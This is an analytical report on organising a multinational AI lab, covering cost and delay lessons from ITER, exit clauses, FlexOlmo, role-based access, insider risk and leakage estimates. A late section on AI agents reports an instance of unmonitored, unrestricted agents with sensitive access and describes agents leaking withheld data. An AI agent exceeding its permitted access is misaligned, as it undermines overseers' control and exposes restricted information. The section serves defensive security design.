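By early 2014, ITER's expected completion had slipped from 2016 to 2020 and its estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, an increase of €4.2 billion. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* adds that the 2024 plan delayed the end of assembly by ten years, to 2035, and the end of the whole project by 17 years, to 2059. The first fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, is now due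 in 2035. Under the original plan, ITER would have produced its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2018.

A single cash total is hard to give because each member calculates the cost of its own components in its own currency. In 2014, two American government offices valued the same 9.1% stake at $3.9 billion and $6.5 billion. Because credits are fixed, members must also cover overruns from their national budgets, and a finance ministry can resist paying. The EU has already cut Fusion for Energy's budget for 2021–2027 by €1.05 billion, or 18.9%, and the auditors doubt that it can keep funding the higher costs.

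It seems safe to conclude that dividing the work between members made ITER slower and more expensive, though not by how much. Bigot wrote that successive reports had found that the disadvantages of the procurement system outweighed its benefits. He was asking for more central power, but his judgement fits the evidence from the vacuum vessel. The size of the effect is unclear because nobody has built a second ITER under one management to compare, and other things could also explain some of the delay and extra cost. The machine is the first of its kind, its designers have changed the material of the inner wall from beryllium to tungsten, and Fusion for Energy attributes €224 million of extra cost, in 2008 prices, to the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. NEI Magazine also names defective components as a cause of the latest increase.

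Delay would probably hurt an AI lab more than the extra cost. While a fusion reactor that starts ten years late is still a useful experiment, a language model that arrives even two years late is far worse than its competitors, and the lab's members might have done better to rent one of those.

### Who owns the results and what a leaving member hands over

Under the MWGaiaDN agreement, results belong to the partner that generated them. Applied to national modules, this rule would give Canada the dataset, Japan the base model and South Korea the finished model, even though the finished model contains the work of all five countries. The members would almost certainly dispute who may run or sell it. A safer rule would make the weights the joint property of the members and give each of them a permanent licence to run the model. Each country would still own the tools it builds for its own stage,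 subject to licence.

The licence matters most when a partner leaves. Under the standard contract, that partner must keep granting access to its results, and to the earlier knowledge it agreed to contribute, as if it had stayed until the end of the project. The others can use this material free of charge for their project work, unless the partners agreed otherwise for the earlier knowledge. They must show that without it their work would be impossible, significantly delayed or significantly more expensive.

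A partner that leaves voluntarily and with the others' consent keeps access to results developed up to that date, but one that the others expel for a serious breach loses its access rights as soon as it receives formal notice. The expelled partner must also pay the reasonable extra costs of having others take over its work, up to a limit. On request, partners must return or destroy confidential information, but their duty of secrecy generally ends five years after the final payment.

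For an AI lab, the gap is in the software clause. Access rights include no right to receive source code, and the partner granting access only has to supply whatever documentation it has. If Canada left under these terms, it would have to let the others keep using its dataset and perhaps run its cleaning program. But it wouldn't have to show them the rule that deletes tables, so they couldn't correct it. The contract also doesn't cover the knowledge in people's heads, which is much of the recipe.

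A joint lab therefore needs a stricter exit clause, and members need to hand over most of the material before anyone wants to leave. Each member could deposit its source code, settings, training logs and notes on failed runs in an encrypted archive, which the integrator may open only if that member leaves. Once a year, engineers from another member could test whether the archive is complete by trying to rebuild a small version of the stage from it alone. The clause could also require a departing member to make its engineers available for, say, six months. A government that leaves in anger may ignore that promise, so the archive matters more.

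Such a rehearsal teaches a second country part of the recipe, so it sacrifices some of the secrecy that made national modules attractive. The lab could limit this by using a small need-to-know group for the test.

ITER has had only mild cases of countries leaving. The United Kingdom stopped being a member of Fusion for Energy, the European agency for ITER, in January 2020, after leaving Euratom, the EU's nuclear community. It later chose its own fusion strategy. Switzerland dropped out at the end of 2020 and rejoined in January 2026. Both had taken part through Europe's share, so the agency remained responsible for Europe's components. The departure of a full member such as Japan or South Korea would test the arrangement much more severely.

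### The nearest AI precedents

OpenEuroLLM began in 2025 to build open language models for European languages. Charles University in Prague coordinates about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, with a budget of roughly €37 million. As is usual in EU-funded research, the partners divide the work into packages, each with a lead partner and several contributors. A package can resemble a stage, but partners from several countries usually share it. In 2025, OpenEuroLLM and HPLT, a related European project, released reference models for 38 languages. Each model has only about 2 billion weights and serves mainly as a baseline for comparing training data, so they are weak evidence of whether such a consortium could build a leading model.

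A more radical idea is to divide the model itself. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for several owners to train parts of one model without showing each other their data. This could suit a joint lab whose members hold medical records or government archives. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members pool their proprietary datasets, and with this method they could do so without handing over the data.

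FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them process each token. Every data owner starts with the same model, trained on public data. The owner makes two copies of the model's expert networks, freezes one, and trains the other on its private data. Because the new expert trains alongside the frozen public one, the new expert learns to work with it, and therefore with other experts trained the same way. The owner then sends back the new expert and a list of numbers, *r*, that represents the kind of text the expert suits.

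To combine the experts, the lab puts them side by side and stacks their lists to form the router. For a token represented as *x*, the router gives expert *i* the score *r*ᵢ · *x*. It picks the few experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. To remove an owner's data, the lab deletes that owner's expert and its row in the router, with no further training. This also removes the data's influence, because no other expert trained on it. When the researchers deleted an expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

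In the main comparison, the researchers combined the public model with experts in maths, code and educational text. The table gives average scores over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Experts trained without the frozen public copy | 38.8 |
| Unrestricted model, same computing, half the data | 46.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted model, twice the computing, all the data | 51.5 |

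FlexOlmo scored 10.9 points higher than the public model, an improvement of about 30%. (The paper's headline figure is 41%, which doesn't follow from these averages.) It also slightly beat a model trained with the same amount of computing and access to everyone's data. It scored 3.7 points below the best unrestricted model, though that one used twice as much computing to train. The low score without the frozen copy indicates that owners can work separately only if they all build on the same model.

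A version with three experts also needed 2.5 times as much computing to run as an ordinary model of the same family. The experts can reveal some of their training data, too. The combined model reproduced 0.7% of documents in the maths collection almost exactly when given their opening words, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on them. For sensitive records, Shi and colleagues recommend a training method that sets a mathematical limit on such leaks.

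The guarantee of removal also has limits. The best FlexOlmo score came after a final adjustment of the whole router, which might leave faint traces of a deleted expert in the other rows. Without that adjustment the score fell only to 46.7, so a lab that expects departures could skip it. More seriously, the lab can delete an expert only from copies it controls. If the members already have their own copies of the combined model, a country that leaves can ask them to delete its expert but can't easily check that they have.

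FlexOlmo lets a lab divide the data stage by subject or by owner, and also the later part of pretraining, in which each owner trains its own expert. It can't divide the first and largest part of pretraining, because someone has to train the public model before the others can start. In the experiment, this took 1 trillion tokens, compared with 50 billion for each expert. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether members could divide post-training. A lab would presumably have to post-train the combined model, which would require access to every expert. Each expert fits only the public model it was trained with, so when the lab replaces that model, members have to train their experts again, and a country that has left by then will have no part in the new version.

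## Mixing nationals in every team and granting access by role

ITER ended up with mixed teams at the boundaries between its national modules. A joint AI lab could use mixed teams in every stage from the start, which would make most of the contracts between stages unnecessary. But in the five-member lab, someone would have to decide what each of the 500 staff may access, and governments that don't fully trust each other would have to accept those decisions.

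The usual method is role-based access control, in which administrators attach permissions to roles rather than to individuals, and assign each person one or more roles. This saves a lot of clerical work. A lab with 500 staff and 200 kinds of file, program and machine would have 100,000 individual permissions to settle. With 25 roles, it would have 5,000, plus a list of who holds which role. For a joint lab, the more important benefit is probably that every member's government can read the table of 25 roles, and object to it, before the lab hires anyone.

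### Turning tasks into roles

A lab should define roles by task, since job titles are a poor guide to what people need to open. For each regular task, the team lists the assets it requires and whether people need to read them, change them or just use them. Tracing the missing tables, for example, required the cleaning program, some raw web pages and the test scores, but not the weights or the pretraining settings. Tasks that need nearly the same assets can share a role. If one of them also needs something much more sensitive, it should have its own role. Otherwise dozens of people will have access that only two of them need, twice a year.

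The table below is a simplified example. Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate. "Change" includes reading. "Run" means starting a program or querying a model without seeing the code or copying the weights, and "search" means using a tool that returns only matching passages.

| Role | Raw data | Training code | Hyperparameters | Experiment results | Weights |
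|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Change | Run | None | Read, for data trials | None |
| Pretraining engineer | Read | Change | Change | Read, for data and pretraining | Run |
| Post-training engineer | Search | Change, for post-training | Read | Read, for all stages | Run |
| Evaluator | Search | None | None | Read, for tests | Run |
| Infrastructure engineer | None | Change, for speed and reliability | Read, in part | Read, for speed and crashes | None |
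| Weights custodian | None | None | None | None | Copy, with a second person |

Several entries are compromises. Data engineers have to run the training code for their small trial models. The lab can preset and hide the hyperparameters for those trials, although that makes a failed trial harder to diagnose. Evaluators can use the search tool to look for copies of their test questions without seeing the rest of the data. The post-training role is the hardest to restrict because it depends heavily on data, pretraining and infrastructure. Its staff would know more of the recipe than almost anyone else, and a government would consider this when deciding where to place its best people.

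Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has planned something similar. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still lists non-binding plans from October 2024 for several clearance levels and role-based permissions, which would cover training techniques and hyperparameters. Researchers would also get tools that don't require direct access to the weights. The company's later security reports deal mostly with the weights, so they are less useful to a lab worried about what people remember of the recipe.

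### Setting the size of each need-to-know group

A hundred people might hold the pretraining role, which is too many to share details like the exact proportions of the data mixture. Need-to-know groups therefore consist of named people, and a new colleague in the same job doesn't automatically become a member.

The lab can set the size of each group by listing the tasks that would fail without the item, counting the people who do them and adding a small reserve. For the data mixture, that might mean four people who choose it, four who run the main training, two who lead post-training and two in reserve, or 12 of the 500. The group should include people from at least two members, because otherwise one country would control something the whole lab depends on. However, each additional member adds a government that could leave with the secret. Every group also needs an expiry date and an owner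 who justifies each person's inclusion. Publishing the number of people from each member would probably prevent some resentment, since staff tend to imagine that a secret group is larger and more one-sided than it is.

OpenAI has used groups like this for whole projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes a policy of "information tenting", under which staff could open only the projects they were cleared for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, code-named Strawberry, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. The public accounts all go back to a July 2025 Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

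Some employees found this nearly impossible to work with. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* repeats one person's complaint that "You either had everything or nothing" and adds that the company has since refined the policy. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. It gives no source for the last two claims. Nobody has published a measurement of the delay.

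The complaint suggests that a joint lab needs a level of access between full membership and none. People outside the data-mixture group could learn, for example, that the model was trained on few tables and very little Norwegian, without learning the proportions. This would often help a post-training engineer find a fault, but not when the cause is something that nobody in the group thought worth mentioning.

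In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint for a European lab, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) instead propose "Systems Engineers", technical staff who follow all of the institution's programmes and connect teams that would otherwise work in isolation. They note that DARPA, the American defence research agency, spent 7–9% of its research budget on such people in 2017. A 500-person lab with the same share of its staff in this role would have 35 to 45 Systems Engineers. That is a lot of people with a broad view of the recipe, so a lab with strict groups might do better with five or ten.

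The same blueprint keeps sensitive work in central in-house teams and spreads less sensitive research among partner institutions, whose access depends on trust and security clearance. The centre's *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* argues that concentrating researchers in one place makes strict security and graded access possible. Mixed teams need to work in one place anyway, because a lab can't easily control who overhears conversations at sites in five countries.

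### Second approvals, logs and changes of job

A few actions should require more than one person's permission, including copying the weights, adding someone to a need-to-know group, altering the access logs and opening a member's archive of code and notes. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a system for weights. To get access, an employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

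A joint lab should change one detail and require the two people to come from different members. Otherwise, two engineers from the same ministry could keep approving each other's requests. This is a rare case in which the procedure has to consider nationality, and the rule applies equally to every member.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy at one megabyte a second, which gives security staff time to notice. But the limit does almost nothing to protect the training recipe, because a file of hyperparameters is tiny. To protect the recipe, a lab has to rely on restricting who can see it and keeping a record of who has.

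That record should show who opened, changed or ran each asset, in which role, and who approved it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a plan to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. In a joint lab, the log reviewers should also be a mixed team, because they can see the outline of everyone's work. Copies of the logs should be kept in at least two countries, out of reach of any one member's administrators.

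Access then has to change when people change roles, so an engineer who moves from data to pretraining should lose her old permissions on the day she gets the new ones. Otherwise, the most experienced staff gradually collect access to everything. Every three months, the owner of each role could confirm who still needs its access, and unused permissions could lapse. The lab can't withdraw what the engineer remembers, however, so it should keep a permanent list of every role and group she has belonged to. If her country leaves, the lab can learn much more about what she might know from that list than from her current permissions.

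### The day a member gives notice

On the day a member gives notice, the lab should suspend the accounts of everyone that member has lent. Administrators should also end their open sessions, cancel their security keys, collect their laptops, stop any AI agents working for them and replace passwords they shared with others. The membership agreement should make this automatic for every country. An engineer has less reason to feel accused if she loses access under a clause her own government signed, and security staff don't have to argue about whether she seems trustworthy.

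The rule is weak because a government can choose when to give notice. If it wants files, its staff can collect them in the months before. The cut-off therefore works only alongside small groups, short permissions and someone reading the logs. Speed also matters, and most organisations are slow. *Zero risk isn't the job*, by Anthropic's deputy security chief (Clinton, 2026), cites Ponemon Institute figures that organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident.

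A sudden cut-off also hurts the lab, which could lose a fifth of every team overnight while the remaining staff still have questions about the departing engineers' work. Those engineers could stay for the handover period and answer questions in person, with their accounts closed. Suspension and expulsion are easier in one respect, because the other members choose the date and can prepare for it.

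### Staff whom the lab employs and staff whom governments lend

Who pays the Canadians also matters a great deal, though the discussion so far has not distinguished between them. The lab can employ people itself, or governments and national institutes can lend their own staff for a few years and keep paying them.

An employee of the lab owes it a duty of confidentiality, depends on it for a career and may be able to stay if her country leaves. If 60 of the 100 Canadians had lab contracts and all 60 stayed, the lab would lose 40 people instead of 100 when Canada left. But some might not stay, because the host country might not renew their visas, or Canada might cancel the security clearances it had issued or offer them good jobs at home. The agreement should specify whether these employees keep their access. A reasonable default is to suspend their access to the most sensitive items until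 the remaining members have reviewed each case.

Lent staff eventually go home anyway. This is much of the attraction for the government that sends them, because they return with skills that its own industry can use. So a lab with many lent staff continuously leaks part of its recipe to its members, and a member that leaves only stops receiving more. Lent staff also have two employers to please, as ITER's deputy directors-general did. A Norwegian evaluator whose ministry decides her next promotion may hesitate to report that data supplied by Norway made a model answer badly in Norwegian.

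Unequal pay can also cause trouble in mixed teams. At JET, a European fusion experiment in England, British staff remained employees of the UK Atomic Energy Authority and earned much less than colleagues on European contracts. A European court ruled against the arrangement in 1996. The problem would be worse at a joint AI lab, because it would compete for staff with companies that pay far more than any ministry.

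It seems best to require lab employment for the need-to-know groups and the post-training role, and to welcome lent staff in evaluation, where governments have good reason to want their own experts. Companies already base some access on employment. Anthropic (2026) publishes its safety roadmap with redactions and gives the full version to all its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company. Members will resist the requirement because no government would have its own official present when the lab makes the decisions that are its most valuable secrets.

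### What the companies' standards cover

A joint lab can't just copy a leading company's security, because companies have left out the threat that a joint lab should worry about most. Anthropic's 2025 standard covers criminals, corporate spies and "basic insiders", but excludes sophisticated insiders and anyone working under the influence of a state. Anthropic had widened that exclusion the same month. Before then, it exempted only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Its risk report of February 2026 defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, so Anthropic doesn't promise that the standard will protect the weights from the people whose job is to handle them.

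This order of priorities may be sensible for a private company. But in a joint lab, every lent engineer has an open and legitimate tie to a government that might one day leave the lab. The lab has to plan for the insiders whom Anthropic's standard excludes, and it has very little published practice to learn from.

RAND, an American research institute, grades the security of model weights from level 1 to level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a rough outside estimate that the leading companies are at level 3, which should stop criminal groups and some insiders but not better-resourced attackers. Anthropic's own policy recommends something close to level 4 for the whole industry once AI can automate much of AI research. It also recommends internal compartments and monitoring at that point, binding everyone, including the chief executive. The company says it can't commit to these recommendations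 on its own.

Even the current level takes a lot of staff. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles. The same share of a 500-person lab would be 26 people. In April 2026 the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. Among other things, they had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

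OpenAI has also given up research time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and was holding back its largest planned run. Many research jobs involving its Astra model were on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. Both companies were responding largely to what their models could do on a network, so these figures overstate the research time lost to role-based access alone. Still, they show that a lab that tightens security late may have to stop research to do it.

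There is less evidence about benefits. Anthropic reports that limiting outbound data forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which made it better at detecting problems. It also says that stricter review of code changes didn't slow its engineers significantly. Both claims are the company's own assessments of its work. No company has published an estimate of how many leaks its compartments prevented, and it's hard to see how one could.

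### BigScience

The best example of mixed teams building a large language model is BigScience, which ran from May 2021 to mid-2022. Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, coordinated more than 1,000 researchers from about 60 countries. They divided themselves into about 30 working groups by task, such as collecting data, designing the model and evaluating it. People could join several groups, and most kept their jobs at universities and companies.

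The result was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights that works in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. It trained for about three and a half months on 384 processors of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, using a computing grant worth roughly €3 million. So working groups that cross borders can take a model through every stage, and people who belong to two groups can pass knowledge from one to the other without a contract.

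The main training run depended on far fewer people. About half a dozen Hugging Face employees prepared and ran it, with help from volunteers and from engineers at Nvidia, Microsoft and the French computing centre. A small core would probably do the most critical work in a joint lab too. The lab would have to make sure that this core was mixed by nationality, which BigScience had no reason to do.

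BigScience published the weights, the code and even the training logs while the run was in progress, so it didn't test the hardest parts of this design. Nobody had to work around a closed file or ask for a second approval, and a participant who left took nothing that an outsider couldn't download. The participants were researchers and institutions, and no government could recall a fifth of the staff. Many of them presumably joined because they could publish their work, an incentive that a secret lab can't offer. BigScience was seriously vulnerable in one way, because France supplied the supercomputer, but France never threatened to withdraw it.

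### When AI agents do much of the research

In 2021, people wrote the code and watched the training runs. Clinton reports that by July 2026, an internal AI agent was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff submitted for review. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a search program.

AI agents could make a joint lab easier to secure. If agents adjust the hyperparameters, read the logs and diagnose crashes, the people in charge may only have to set the goal and judge the outcome. The group of 12 for the data mixture might shrink to four or five. Much of what engineers now remember would exist only in the agents' notes, on the lab's own machines, so if a member left, its staff would take less of it home.

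But the agent can then open everything that 12 people once knew, and an agent with broad permissions can expose it to whoever gives the instructions, even if nobody has bad intent. For example, a data engineer might ask an agent why a trial failed and get an answer that includes the pretraining settings, which the lab has withheld from her in every file.

The remedy is to make an agent's access depend on the person it is working for. On any task, it should be able to open only what its own role and that person's role both allow:

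permissions for the task = permissions of the agent ∩ permissions of the person

If an agent posts its answers in a shared channel, the same rule should apply to everyone who can read it. An agent that keeps notes between tasks also needs separate notes for each need-to-know group. Otherwise, something it learned while working for one group could appear in an answer to someone outside that group.

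Clinton distinguishes two kinds of agent. Some have their own account for one narrow purpose, while others are directed by an employee at a keyboard who is responsible for what they do. Responsibility becomes unclear when an agent falls between the two, using an employee's identity in systems the employee isn't watching. This is more serious for a joint lab than for a company, because an unexplained log entry could become a dispute between governments. Each agent should therefore have its own identity in the logs, a named person responsible for it, a list of permitted tools and an off switch.

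Agents can also ask one another for help. Anthropic had an agent for handling technical incidents that could read system logs, post messages and draft documents. In November 2025 the company gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived and asked a second agent, which could write code, to produce a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it took effect, so the controls worked. Clinton concludes that a company should set limits on what an agent can reach rather than rely on what the current model seems able to do. In a joint lab, the rule about shared permissions also has to cover the whole chain of requests between agents, back to the person who started the task.

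Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A new lab with less experience than Anthropic, administrators from five countries and perhaps thousands of agents should expect some similar mistakes.

If the lab rents its agents from an outside company, its recipe passes through that company's computers, and that company can cut off the service. Running an open-weight model on the lab's own machines avoids both problems, though the agents may be less capable. Either way, a government that joined to train its own engineers would be disappointed to get back people who had supervised agents for three years and never tuned a training run themselves.

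## Estimating what a departing member takes with it

When Canada leaves the five-member lab, it may keep finished models' weights, files such as documents and code, and what its engineers remember. The lab should estimate each separately. The choice between national modules and mixed teams hardly affects how much Canada keeps in weights, and it affects files and memories in opposite directions.

### Weights, files and memories

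The easiest thing to estimate is whether a departing member keeps the weights. If every member has a permanent licence and its own copy, Canada leaves with a working model, whatever its staff did in the lab. The lab could instead keep the only copy in one place, or split an encrypted copy so that no member can open it alone, though a member that hosts the machines may be able to keep the weights whatever the agreement says. The lab could use either method whether it gives each country a stage or mixes the teams, so the division of work mainly protects the recipe.

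Access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report about protecting methods. An engineer can read the number and size of the layers straight from the file, though not the data mixture. A departing member can also use the old model to teach a new one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and needed only 3% of the computing used to train the teacher. Those were small models from years ago, and the student was weaker than its teacher, so distillation wouldn't give Canada the lab's next model, but it would reduce the computing needed to build variants of the last one.

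Mixed teams probably protect a lab's documents and code better when a member leaves. A country that runs the data stage as a national module keeps the cleaning program, logs and notes on its own machines, where nobody else can close its accounts, and it often owns those files. In a lab with mixed teams, the lab owns the files, and a departing member gets only what its staff copied before they lost access.

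With national modules, a departing member's engineers remember less of the whole recipe, because Canadians who worked only on data can't remember much about pretraining. Memory matters even though few engineers could recite a table of hyperparameters, because much of a recipe's value lies in knowing what to try. For example, Ai2 learned from a failed experiment to save chat markers for post-training, and an engineer could pass that on in one sentence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which someone could have given away in conversation at a party.

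| What the leaver may keep | With national modules | With mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A full copy, if members hold copies | The same |
| Documents and code | Everything from its own stage | What its staff copied in time |
| Memories | One stage in depth, plus whatever crossed the interfaces | Parts of all five stages |

### What the recipe is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the value of a stolen training method depends on the new owner's processors, data and engineers. A former member could use the method much more easily than a thief could, because it would have 100 engineers who had already done some of the work.

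Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. If the lab improved at the tenfold rate and Canada learned nothing new from anyone, then after one year Canada would need about ten times as much computing as the lab to match its latest model.

Researchers disagree about how much of a leading developer's recipe is secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) attributes 14–18% of the differences in performance between models to the company that made them. It finds that growth in computing mattered far more at the frontier, but that among smaller models some developers were up to 61 times more efficient with their computing than others. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief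 science officer, gives methods a larger role at the frontier, writing that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*, a May 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck doubts that companies have much "secret sauce", because models with public weights aren't far behind despite having less computing power and worse data. But Buck notes that developers probably trained those models partly by distillation, so the developers' methods may lag further behind than the models' scores do.

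Anthropic, at least, acts as though its methods are worth hiding. In 2026, the evaluator METR studied how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

A mid-sized country that leaves a joint lab is likely to have few processors of its own, so it is closer to the smaller developers Mertens studied, for whom good methods made the largest difference. A joint lab should therefore probably assume that its recipe is valuable to a departing member, even if the largest companies could do without it.

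### The share of secrets a leaver knows

Suppose the five stages each have the same number of sensitive items, such as a filtering rule or the cause of a failed run. With national modules, Canada's 100 engineers together know every item in the data stage. If nothing crosses the interfaces, they know no items from the other stages, so Canada leaves with 20% of the lab's items. This share is the same whether two people or 50 know each item, because all of them are Canadian.

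With mixed teams, the number of people matters a great deal. Each stage has 100 staff, of whom 20 are Canadian. If *k* of the 100 know an item, and nationality plays no part in who they are, the chance that at least one of them is Canadian is:

1 − C(80,*k*) / C(100,*k*)

Here C(100,*k*) is the number of groups of *k* people the lab could form from all 100 staff. C(80,*k*) is the number it could form from the 80 who aren't Canadian. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that the group contains no Canadians, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that it contains at least one.

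You can also work this out one person at a time. If three people know an item, the chance that the first isn't Canadian is 80 in 100, then 79 in 99 for the second and 78 in 98 for the third. Multiplying these gives a 51% chance that none of them is Canadian, so there is a 49% chance that at least one Canadian knows the item.

| People who know the item | Chance that Canada knows it | Average number of members that know it |
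|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 49% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 68% | 3.4 |
| 20 | over 99% | 5.0 |

The chances are the same for every member, so the last column is five times the unrounded chance. On these assumptions, mixed teams never leak less than national modules and usually leak far more. If a lab's items were spread evenly over the five rows, Canada would leave with about 55% of them. However, it might know many of them only through one person, who could stay behind or forget.

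Keeping a group small may not keep a departing member's nationals out of it. The need-to-know group for the data mixture had 12 people out of 500. If the lab chose them without regard to nationality, at least one would be Canadian about 93% of the time. But if all 12 came from just two members, there would be only a 40% chance that a member picked at random was one of those two. Adding a thirteenth person from either country wouldn't change that. So to limit leakage on exit, a lab should limit the number of countries in a group as well as the number of people. However, it would then have to choose people partly by nationality, which role-based access otherwise avoids, and three members would know that they had nobody in the group.

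### When colleagues talk and items differ in value

The formula assumes that the *k* people keep the item to themselves. Suppose three people know it and each tells two others in the same stage, chosen at random. Nine people then know it, and the chance that at least one of them is Canadian rises from 49% to 88%. Only conversations between people from different countries can raise this chance, because when one Canadian tells another, Canada already has the information.

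Such conversations are likely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, who rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of adversary, including the least capable. Buck reports learning about one AI company from friends at another, and says that researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets. These are anecdotes from one well-connected person, but if people share secrets across competing companies, they will surely share them with colleagues in the same building.

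The estimate for national modules depends on the even less realistic assumption that nothing crosses the interfaces. If a share *s* of the other stages' items reaches Canada through fault reports, joint trials and visits, Canada leaves with 20% + (80% × *s*) of the total. That is 36% when *s* is a fifth, the same as with mixed teams in which two people know each item, and 49% when *s* is a little over a third, the same as with three people. In the dependency matrix, data and pretraining each need to see how the other works, so a fifth seems quite possible for that pair. Evaluation could probably stay well below that.

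The count also treats every item as equally valuable, which is clearly wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) breaks down the improvement in training methods over roughly a decade. At the amounts of computing common in 2023, 72% of the measured gain came from one change, the move from an older kind of network to the transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. (These shares are on a logarithmic scale, so that gains that multiply each other can be added.) The researchers extrapolated a long way from experiments on very small models, and they left out better data, which Epoch AI's author thinks may account for most of the progress. Still, it would be surprising if a lab's hundred secrets were all worth about the same.

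Suppose a lab has 100 sensitive items, one of which accounts for 72% of their total value. With national modules, the member whose stage contains that item would leave with about 77% of the value, and any other member would leave with about 6%. The average is still 20%, but the lab's loss depends almost entirely on which member leaves. With mixed teams, if three people know the main item, any departing member has a 49% chance of taking it.

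National modules are attractive if the lab can tell in advance which item matters most and which member is least likely to leave, but it will often be wrong about both. For example, a method for choosing training data may seem routine until a model trained on the chosen data outperforms every other lab's.

The formula also assumes that a country's staff are a random sample, but governments send their best people to the posts where they'll learn most. A Canadian who heads the pretraining team will know nearly all of its work, however small the groups are. The history of the Manhattan Project suggests that which posts a country's staff hold matters more than how many staff it has.

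### The British scientists in the Manhattan Project

By the summer of 1941, British scientists had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and their reports helped persuade the United States to start a full programme. The American effort soon dwarfed theirs. In August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which restored an exchange of information that had largely broken down. When the two sides compared progress, the Americans already expected to spend more than $1 billion in total, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, decided it was best to give up on a wartime project at home and send people to America.

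The British worked in mixed teams with the Americans. According to Fakley's *The British Mission*, about 35 joined the group at Berkeley that was separating uranium with magnets, and were completely integrated into it. Another 19 joined existing groups at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Otto Frisch led the Anglo-American team that first demonstrated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that squeeze a plutonium core evenly from all sides, and William Penney worked on the explosives.

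The Americans kept the 19 British staff at Los Alamos out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy. This restriction by nationality left Britain without knowledge of an essential part of the work. In the rest of the laboratory, the British learned far more than their numbers would suggest. The laboratory employed thousands, so a group of five chosen at random would seldom have included one of them. But six of the 19 became heads of joint groups and a seventh headed a section.

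In September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that the collaboration should continue after the war. Few people in Congress knew about their agreements. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to give other countries information about designing weapons or producing their materials. Britain lost access to new American results, the production plants and the laboratory. Its last government scientist left Los Alamos in April 1947. The stronger partner's domestic law had overridden its president's promise, and the equivalent in a joint AI lab would be closer to expulsion than withdrawal.

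The law couldn't make the scientists forget what they knew. In January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, and Penney led the design work. On 3 October 1952, Britain tested a plutonium implosion device off the coast of Australia. It was the same general type as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

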